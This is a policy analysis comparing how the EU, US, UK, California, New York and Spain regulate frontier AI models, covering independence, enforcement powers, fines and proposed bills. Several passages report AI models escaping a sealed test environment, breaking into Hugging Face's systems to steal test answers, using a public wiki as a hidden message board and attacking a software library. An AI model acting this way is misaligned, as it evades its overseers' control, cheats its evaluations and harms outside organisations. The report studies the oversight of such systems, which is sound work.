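The AI Office's result depends on which body gets the score. The office is part of the Commission, and the Commission has the legal powers. Scoring the Commission's president as the head would give 0.60 for a five-year term, 0.75 for appointment by national leaders and Parliament, and 1 each for the ban on other jobs and the requirement of independence. The president can serve again, which scores 0, and Parliament can vote out the whole Commission for any reason, which also scores 0:

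(0.60 + 0.75 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.56

That is more than five times the score for the head of the AI Office. Both scores are defensible. The higher one reflects strong protection from national governments, while the lower one reflects how little EU law protects model evaluators from commissioners worried about trade or growth.

Counting how often heads leave, as Hanretty and Koop did, would correct some of these errors and add others. A count of changes within six months of a new government would miss Burns and Fall, who both left more than a year after Trump's return, but a measure of general turnover would include them. If a new prime minister counts as a change of government, de Zoete's appointment as director within weeks of Burnham taking office would count against AISI, even though AISI had an interim director and had advertised the job in June, before Burnham arrived.

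The index has no question about publication either, perhaps because Gilardi designed it for regulators, which mainly make decisions that companies can see and challenge. Testing bodies mainly produce information, so a more useful question for CAISI, AISI and similar offices would be whether staff can publish a model's test results without a politician's permission. Staff at the American centre evidently cannot. AISI publishes a lot of research, but only because successive ministers have let it.

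## Who can enforce rules on frontier models, and how hard have they tried?

The EU AI Office scores slightly higher for formal independence mostly because it helps enforce a law. The EU's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, so there are only four months of enforcement to judge. In that time the Commission has asked many questions but announced no orders or fines. The US Commerce Department took the toughest action of any of the three governments against a frontier developer in 2026, using a law written for other purposes.

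### What the Commission can now do

The AI Office belongs to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the European Commission department that also enforces the EU's rules for online platforms. When the Commission set up the office in January 2024, the AI Act had not yet become law, so the office had no rules to enforce. The Commission describes the office as the foundation for a single system of AI governance, but it has no separate legal existence, and the Commission takes every decision in its own name.

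The Act's main powers are in four articles, as Cornelißen (2026) explained in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German article on the Commission's talk of recalling models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint outside experts to do so, and demand access to it | The information supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
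| 93 | Tell a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model | A structured dialogue usually comes first, and the Commission can make the provider's own promises binding |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can change the amount |

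The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, even if the model complies with every rule. Without these fines, a developer with something to hide would be better off withholding information.

The percentage overtakes the fixed sum once a company's turnover passes €500 million a year, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. For the largest developers, then, the ceiling is about 11 days of worldwide sales. Suppose a developer earns €20 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU:

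Largest fine = 0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

EU sales per day = €4 billion ÷ 365 ≈ €11 million

€600 million ÷ €11 million ≈ 55 days

An Article 93 order that kept all of this developer's models out of the EU for more than eight weeks would cost the company more than the largest possible fine. Such an order is therefore the stronger threat, although it would also hurt the European businesses that had built products on those models.

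The office depends on others to tell it when something has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and another for firms that build products on someone else's model. It also describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the office to systemic risks. The Commission's list of panel members includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research. The panel gives the office expertise it would struggle to hire, but its members serve part-time and cannot compel companies to act.

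### From informal talks to formal requests

Before August the Commission had to rely on companies' cooperation, much as AISI does. In May 2026 its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said OpenAI had offered access, while talks with Anthropic were going well but had not reached a point where he could speculate about access, according to the radio station KFGO. Anthropic did offer ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, the journalist Pisonero Hernández reported. By September 10, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen wrote. The prospect of compulsory access may have encouraged these offers, but ENISA has no powers under the four articles and apparently got access by agreement.

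The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday, August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers and had dealt with the office before August, when its approach was "very cooperative". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, also said in an interview published that Wednesday that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

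The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, a spokesman told Borak (2026). According to Euractiv, these companies had to explain how they followed EU copyright rules, and the Commission chose them because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, so the total overstates the effort against frontier developers.

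Those questions covered the dangers more directly. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how the companies prevented people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The Commission did not send the requests to every provider, she added, because it had been in close contact with some for months.

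OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies in close contact with the Commission, which for several weeks would not say whether it had sent either a formal request. On September 5 OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier refused to say when it had arrived. The timing matters because Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. On September 11 researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of free software, in May.

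That day, Regnier said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order," and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen said it was new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

In October the Commission moved from informal contact with the two companies to formal demands. The AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent requests to both, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. The Commission confirmed this in November, and its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel had contributed questions to the requests. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of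 containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

By the end of November it had announced no model evaluations under Article 92 and no orders under Article 93. If the October report is right, though, it had already found one set of documents inadequate. Inadequate answers to the formal requests would give it grounds to test the models itself.

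### The breach that the Act may not cover

An incident in July prompted much of this. OpenAI was testing two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test they were taking, The Next Web reported. That summer an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

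The breach is highly relevant to a law on systemic risk, because the Commission's list of such risks includes "loss of control" and "cyber offence". But Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, lawyers told the press that this exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach, and the New York Times called the breach a murky area for enforcement.

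The exemption made sense to lawmakers who were thinking about researchers. They thought a university team should not need a compliance department to train an experimental model, and they assumed a model that stayed in the laboratory would not harm anyone outside it. The July breach contradicted that assumption.

The Commission has a few ways around the exemption, but none is certain to work. One is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world. But the Act's definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial outside a laboratory, and a court might be reluctant to apply it to OpenAI's models, which escaped by accident.

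A better argument is that a model on sale in the EU is no longer in development. Its provider has to keep assessing and reducing its risks, including those found in further tests. This argument would cover any of the escaped models that European customers could already use, but not one that OpenAI had yet to release. Cornelißen noted that the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the incident the Commission could address with this argument.

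It could also leave the July events aside and ask whether OpenAI's current safeguards are adequate for the models it sells now. The October requests seem to do this in part, since they include questions about what the companies have changed. A developer that runs its products and experiments on the same infrastructure would have trouble answering questions about one without revealing something about the other.

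OpenAI notified the Commission of the breach under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. This weakens the claim that the Act does not cover escapes, although a careful company may report an incident without conceding that it had to. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that on July 31 Commission officials could say only that they were in talks with both companies. The Act's duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the power to penalize companies for neglecting them would not take effect for another two days.

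These obstacles have little to do with the AI Office's place in the Commission. The Act sets both the exemption and the start date, so a separate regulator would have faced them too.

### How hard is the Commission trying?

The Commission's allies have criticised it too. Axel Voss is a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In an interview after the summer's incidents, which Uuk summarised, he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes. Voss also argued that the Commission had neglected liability, the right of people harmed by an AI system to claim damages. That would give victims a remedy that didn't depend on the AI Office.

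In November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders, asking the Commission to follow its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. One of the groups, Pour Demain, has also recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

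Virkkunen replied for the Commission in October that the existing rules could deal with rogue agents, as reported in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that EU officials also point to the threat of fines and bans. Regnier had gone further in September, calling the Act "fully enforced" when the Commission had sent one round of letters.

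Voss's complaint about speed is a little unfair so far. Three weeks is a short time for sending the first formal requests, and the two companies had received more demanding ones within about two and a half months. Delays are more likely to come later, and DG CONNECT's record under the Digital Services Act gives some idea of when.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission enforces it with tools similar to those in the AI Act, though DSA fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's ceiling. In March 2024 the Commission used the DSA to ask Bing, Google Search, TikTok and five other services how they were limiting the risks of generative AI before that year's elections, according to Agence Europe, a news service on EU affairs. Bing had not answered by May 17, 64 days after the first request, so the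 Commission sent a binding request with a ten-day deadline and a warning about sanctions (Agence Europe, *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*).

Getting to an outcome took longer, and the time depended a good deal on what kind of outcome it was.

| Case | Opened | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos | April 2024 | TikTok withdrew the rewards in the EU and made a binding promise not to bring them back, August 2024 | Under 4 months |
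| AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace | March 2024 | Binding promises on illegal products and other matters, June 2025 | 15 months |
| X, Elon Musk's social network | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | Just under 2 years |

The first fine under the DSA, against X, concerned fairly simple matters: a misleading "verified" badge, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The Commission left the harder parts of the case, on illegal content and manipulation, for later. The decision took two years, which is quick by European standards, since Ireland's privacy regulator took more than three times as long to decide its Google case. But a frontier model can be obsolete in less than a year.

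If the October requests led to a fine on the same timetable as X's, it would arrive in the autumn of 2028. Companies would have released about 40 more major models by then, at the rate of 20 a year assumed earlier for estimating testers' workload. The fine might still deter others and would settle what the law means, but it could do nothing about the model that caused the problem.

TikTok Lite is a more useful precedent. Within days of opening the case, the Commission threatened to suspend the rewards scheme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily and made formal promises that summer. Article 93 of the AI Act allows a similar bargain over a model. But the rewards scheme was a minor feature that TikTok could drop without much loss. A developer would fight much harder over its best model, probably with its own government's help. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners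 had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. The Commission's double role as promoter and regulator will matter most when it considers ordering a model's withdrawal, because that step is the most likely to start a trade dispute.

DG CONNECT can also regulate OpenAI under the DSA, which carries higher fines than the AI Act, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarised, thinks the DSA is the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as risks to elections and children. The DSA does not cover how a company trains a model, so only the AI Act could deal with a model's escape from a test. Böswald found that the main gap was between the two enforcement teams, and recommended that they connect their risk assessments.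 Having both teams in one department should make that easier, which is a point in favour of the office's origin.

### Export controls in Washington

CAISSI cannot require developers to hand over documents or models, or to delay a release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set voluntary access at up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, CAISSI's parent, the Commerce Department, acted much more forcefully.

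On June 12 the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

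Export controls let the department require a company to get a licence before it sends a sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners at home. Congress wrote these powers with weapons and other military technology in mind. They do not require the department to find that a product is unsafe or to consult CAISI.

As a show of force, this was far more effective than anything the Commission has done. It removed two leading models in the time the AI Office took to send its first letters. So far, an American government department has done more to decide which frontier models Europeans can use than the European regulator has. The withdrawal showed European companies how suddenly a model they relied on could disappear, and Cornelißen advised software developers to build products that could easily switch to another provider's model. In July, members of the European Parliament questioned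 an Anthropic employee about American control over access to frontier models, White reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The action reveals less about the department's capacity to regulate. A regulator that withdraws a product normally explains which rule the company broke and how to fix the violation, so that other companies can avoid the same mistake. An export restriction can begin and end without such an explanation. The administration was also in open conflict with Anthropic over military use of its technology, which makes it harder to tell how far concern about the models drove the decision. Even if that concern did drive it, other developers could not have learned from the affair what level of risk would lead to another restriction.

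### Access by invitation in London

Unlike the Commerce Department, AISI has published a great deal about what makes a model dangerous but cannot stop anyone from releasing one.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet done so for AISI. Access improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. But each company still chooses whether to give AISI access, and Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model in September 2026.

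Companies benefit from letting AISI test their models. Its testers find weaknesses that a developer would rather learn about before its customers do, and the company can tell buyers and ministers that a government institute has examined its model. These benefits shrink when the company is in a hurry, expects bad news or can get similar testing from a private firm, so AISI may be least likely to get timely access to the models it most needs to see. Because access depends on goodwill, the developer also chooses the terms, including how many days the testers have and whether they can examine a version without its safeguards.

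One advantage of voluntary access is that engineers may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine their company, and the company's lawyers will have less reason to read every email first. AISI has tested far more frontier models than the AI Office is known to have evaluated with its legal powers, although AISI had a three-year head start and many more testers. If the Commission's formal requests make companies more guarded, it could receive more documents but learn less about the models.

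The table sets out who could take each step against a frontier developer in December 2026.

| Step | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain documents | The Commission can demand them, and has | CAISSI can ask | AISI can ask |
| Test a model | The Commission can demand access, but has announced no evaluation | CAISSI can ask | AISI can ask, and usually gets access |
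| Take a model off the market | The Commission can order it, but has not | The Commerce Department did it through export controls | No power designed for this |
| Fine the developer | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Only for breaking other laws, such as export rules | Only for breaking other laws |

### Can a parent department's powers stand in for the regulator's own?

The EU's AI Office can more or less enforce rules on frontier models. The AI Act gives it powers designed for its work, and the staff who study companies' answers also draft the next step. The office loses some control when the final decision goes to commissioners, who have other interests to weigh. It has not yet sent them a case difficult enough to show how much that matters.

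The American arrangement does not tie restrictions to test results. CAISSI's testers and the department's export officials report to the same secretary, so a worrying result could in principle lead to a restriction within days. But the secretary can impose a restriction without a test result, and CAISSI cannot compel one, however alarming its findings. Its staff can do careful work that changes nothing, and developers have little reason to fear them in particular.

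The threat may still help CAISSI. A company that has seen Anthropic lose two models for 19 days has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" test, and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 suggests that a request from Washington now has some influence. This cooperation lasts only as long as companies expect the department to act again. A new secretary could drop the practice without asking Congress, just as a new Interior secretary undid the offshore drilling split.

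AISI can draw on few powers held elsewhere in government. Ministers can block foreign takeovers of sensitive British companies on security grounds, and in 2023 the Cabinet Office took over the unit that reviews these deals. That power would matter if someone tried to buy a British AI laboratory, but ministers could not use it to make a developer in San Francisco hand over an unreleased model.

The clause that ministers have proposed for the cyber security bill would change this. It would give the power to inspect companies to the government rather than AISI, so companies could still talk freely to the institute's testers, and a minister could step in when a company won't cooperate. But AISI would have to ask the minister to use the power, and a minister who wants the company's investment could refuse in private. Parliament could prevent this by making ministers publish such requests and give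 a reason whenever they turn one down.

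## How do AI bodies with other origins compare?

Britain kept its testers in a ministry unit, while in 2025 legislators in California and New York made existing agencies with other duties responsible for frontier AI. Spain had founded a new AI agency in 2023. The Californian, New York and Spanish agencies are the nearest thing to a comparison group for the offices in London, Washington and Brussels, although the Spanish agency does not deal with frontier models.

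### California's emergency office

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) normally coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The governor signed the state's frontier AI law, *SB 53*, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect three months later. The law required Cal OES to set up one channel for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident", and another for large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to submit confidential summaries of their own risk assessments.

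By May 2026 the office had opened a portal for both. The state's existing cybersecurity centre runs it, according to Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which lists no staff, budget or number of reports for the AI work.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers have 15 days to report an incident, or less if people are in imminent danger. The law defines incidents narrowly. They include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California State Assembly summarised as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a loss of control over a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI's escaped models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company would have had to report that breach only if the models had deceived it to get round its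 controls in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute at length whether they had.

The confidential channel may be more useful. Large developers must send California's office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The office can therefore learn about risks in models still in the laboratory, where the Commission's powers are in doubt, though it can do much less than the Commission about them.

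The attorney general enforces the law and can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, but has little to measure a developer against. According to the Assembly's analysis, the law sets no particular standard and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company with a weak safety plan complies as long as it publishes the plan, follows it and tells the truth about it. The California Legislature (2025) listed three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors. The law also strengthens protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, who may be the state's best way of finding out whether a company is telling the truth.

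In 2027 the office must start sending the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, which will give outsiders their first official view of the scheme. The law, as published on the legal database CounselStack, bars the office from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If the law works as intended, the public may see a handful of anonymous incidents a year.

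### New York's financial regulator

New York's first plan closely resembled California's. Under the original RAISE Act, developers would have kept unredacted safety documents for the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Under the final version, safety reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

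*What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reported that state officials said the placement would build on the department's existing work. The department has some experience with unfamiliar technology. It wrote licensing rules for virtual currency firms in 2015 and cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers in 2017. Its examiners know how to find gaps in a company's risk documents, but they have never tested an AI model, and the law does not clearly require them to.

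New York's office will report to the superintendent of financial services, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and its rulemaking power is much wider than that of Cal OES. The office will also publish an annual report. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The money at stake is small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns $3 million in about 80 minutes:

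$20 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $2.3 million an hour

$3 million ÷ $2.3 million ≈ 1.3 hours

The EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be 200 times New York's. New York's fines will therefore matter mainly for the publicity they bring and for what the state's lawyers learn while preparing a case.

The office had nothing to enforce in 2026 because the law was not yet in force. It did not yet have a name when Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating the development of frontier AI models* described it. Its funding may prove more secure than the federal testing centre's, because the department usually recovers its costs from the firms it supervises and could charge AI developers too.

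The federal government could still override both state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the greater threats are the courts and bills in Congress that would override the laws. Even without an override, Cal OES and the New York office may each accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, although California's office can do so only if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict.

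### Spain's new agency

Spain's Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) is the only one of the three that a government created as an entirely new body. Parliament authorised it in the budget law of December 2021, more than two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. The founding decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), describes a state agency with its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy, all of which AISI lacks.

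The agency is still close to its parent department, the Ministry for Digital Transformation. Six representatives of various ministries sit on its governing council, according to ESMARTCITY's *Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial inicia su actividad presencial* (2025). Its first director, Ignasi Belda, left after about 18 months. The ministry's secretary of state for AI proposed his successor, Alberto Gago, who had worked in that secretariat since 2020 and had helped set up the agency (AESIA, 2025).

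The secretariat's job includes developing Spain's AI industry, and the agency shares some of that work. In April 2026 Gago told a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament, that AESIA's purpose is to promote the development and responsible use of AI as well as to protect citizens' rights. Gago also used part of the opening statement to discuss Spain's rise of 13 places in a Stanford University ranking of national AI activity. AESIA has a new building and a separate legal identity, but its mandates still conflict because its founders made it responsible for both promoting AI and protecting the public.

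Hiring has been slow. The government had expected 80 employees by 2025, as La Voz de Ibiza, a local news site, reported from a parliamentary answer. In December 2025 the agency expected to reach 55 within three months. It had advertised 19 permanent posts that March, and AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026) named the successful candidates on July 1, 2026, more than 15 months later. It listed 15 people:

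| Post | People appointed |
|---|---|
| General graduate posts | 8 |
| Computing specialists for AI | 3 |
| Mathematics specialist for AI | 1 |
| Adviser on AI innovation systems | 1 |
| Communications adviser | 1 |
| Institutional relations specialist | 1 |

At most five of these posts are clearly technical, though some of the general graduates may have technical degrees. A separate legal form does not by itself speed up hiring. AESIA had its own legal personality but still recruited through the ordinary public competition, with scored exams and a published ranking, while AISI, a ministry unit, got permission to skip open competition.

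The agency's spending plans also suggest that it advises more than it tests. In August 2026 the cabinet let it commit money for future years, and Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026) lists about €6.7 million in planned contracts and agreements for 2026 to 2028. Of that, €2.25 million is for administrative support, €2 million is for university chairs in AI, and €200,000, or 3%, is for an agreement on AI safety. The total excludes salaries and other running costs.

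### What AESIA can and cannot decide

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) describes AESIA as having had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. That is the AI Act's maximum for the most serious violations, but Spain has not yet put the penalties into national law. Its AI bill was still open for amendments in June 2026, according to Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, explained in a legal opinion that the bill would classify violations as minor, serious or very serious, cap the fines for each, and settle which authorities may impose them. Until parliament passes the bill, a company that AESIA fined would have a good argument for an appeal.

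Gago did not mention any fines in the April statement. The agency had published 16 guides to the AI Act, answered more than 700 questions from citizens and companies, and helped run a "sandbox", a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. One committee member asked how Gago could be so sure, as the press had reported, that no banned AI system was operating in Spain. Other countries seem to value the agency's advice. Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) reported that the agency had hosted officials from Poland and Lithuania to help them apply the Act.

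AESIA's remit covers AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications. Only the Commission enforces the rules on the underlying general-purpose models, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026).

In April 2026, AESIA's staff were running technical tests with Spain's Women's Institute on Grok, the family of models used on the social network X, to find out how the models affect women and girls. Gago said they would send their conclusions to the Commission, which was already investigating Grok. A national agency can therefore contribute evidence about a general-purpose model, but the Commission decides what to do with it.

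### Existing authorities in other EU countries

Unlike Spain, most EU governments relied on institutions they already had, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of national laws and appointments. Cyprus gave the whole job to its communications commissioner. Ireland spread it across some 15 authorities, as Euronews (2025) reported. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and Hungary named a minister.

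They were also late. Countries had to appoint authorities by August 2, 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin found only eight of the 27 on the European Commission's list of single contact points, the bodies that represent each country's AI regulators. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of the eight, including Spain, as still awaiting a final national decision.

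The Commission's list slightly overstates the delay. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had appointed both kinds of authority the Act requires, including Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which were not on the Commission's list in the spring. Twelve more countries had done part of the work, and six had not appointed anyone.

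All nine countries that had finished used existing bodies, but so did most of those that had not, so it is hard to credit the choice of body for the speed. Germany chose its existing network regulator and was still waiting for parliament to pass the law. Poland had the slower task of creating a new commission, and its bill had passed only the lower house. Ireland also planned a new national AI office, but only to coordinate the 15 bodies it had already appointed.

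The three bodies' start-up times fit the theory better, although there are only three of them.

| | California (Cal OES) | New York (new office) | Spain (AESIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of origin | Added-duty agency | Added-duty agency, with a new office inside it | Purpose-built regulator |
| From legal approval to start | 3 months | 12 months | About 30 months |
| Staff | Existing cybersecurity centre | Office not yet at work | 55 expected in early 2026 |
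| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation, through the attorney general | $3 million for repeat violations | €35 million, once Spanish law is settled |
| Covers frontier models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known work by late 2026 | Reporting portal | None yet | Guides, advice, a sandbox and tests of Grok |

An agency that already has offices, lawyers and a computer system can start within months if the new duty is simple. Receiving reports is one of the simplest regulatory duties, and Cal OES would probably have taken far longer if the law had required it to test models. Spain's 30 months include the time ministers took to write a decree for an agency that had no AI Act to enforce yet. A purpose-built body can also start quickly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had far more money, opened a year after Congress created it.

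Expertise is harder to compare because these bodies need different kinds of it. A medicines agency that takes on AI in medical devices already knows how to recognize a dangerous device, so the European practice of using existing regulators makes sense for AI systems of this kind. That advantage disappears with frontier models because they can be used across many sectors. California's cybersecurity staff may come closest to having the relevant expertise, because they can judge a report about a stolen or escaped model better than an ordinary emergency planner could.

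Enforcement has barely started anywhere in this group. The nearest contrast is in Spain, where the AEPD has been quicker to confront organisations over AI than AESIA, the agency created for the purpose. In *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), the AEPD announced that it had warned a company about a planned tool for screening CVs. Two weeks later it warned two town councils about video surveillance projects with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). These were formal warnings about plans, without fines. The AEPD could issue them because it had data protection law to rely on, while AESIA was still waiting for its own law.

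## Would a new, separate frontier AI regulator do better?

No government has created a new agency to regulate frontier models, so the case for one rests on proposals and analogies. Most of the proposals come from Washington. Members of Congress wrote several bills on frontier AI in 2026, and nearly all would assign regulation to an existing department. Supporters of a separate agency have published much less about how it would run.

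### Whom the American proposals would empower

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, called for a separate agency in June 2026. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, he named the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as models, and said the new agency should be stronger than the Commerce Department's testing office. The three models differ in their independence. The NRC belongs to no department, while the energy commission sits inside the Energy Department but makes its own decisions. The FAA is an ordinary part of the Transportation Department, and until 1996 Congress also expected it to promote air travel. U.S. airlines still have a very good safety record, though they also have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes.

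The other proposals leave the main powers with cabinet departments.

| Proposal | Who would hold the main powers | Strongest power over a developer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's agency | A new agency outside the Commerce Department | Unspecified safety standards and checks | Outlined in an interview |
| Bill to write the testing centre into law | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Testing and advice | Passed by a House committee in June, not enacted |
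| Great American AI Act | The testing centre's director, whom the commerce secretary would appoint | Audits by licensed private firms | Draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The commerce secretary and a new under secretary | Suspending a model | Introduced in July, not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department | Ordering a company to slow or shut down a model | Introduced in July, not enacted |
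| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | Compulsory testing before release | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the most complete scheme. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its heaviest duties fall on developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed private "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after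 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

This power would reach models still in the laboratory, where the European Commission's authority is uncertain. The secretary would have to state the reason for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The Commerce Department had no such obligation when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. The bill would bar federal officials from using any other route to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although a secretary could still cite a different reason.

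Fines would be up to $1 million a day for most violations and up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns about $55 million a day, so the maximum fines for one violation would equal roughly 2% and 18% of its daily revenue for as long as the violation lasted. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation, by comparison, is $3 million.

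The bill is much weaker on the office that would run the scheme. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security appears only in a line of the definitions. The bill provides no budget or special hiring powers, yet the under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for developers' safety plans and for licensing the verifiers. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the centre. As the bill stands, the office would be as slow to start as a new agency and as exposed to the secretary as any ministry unit.

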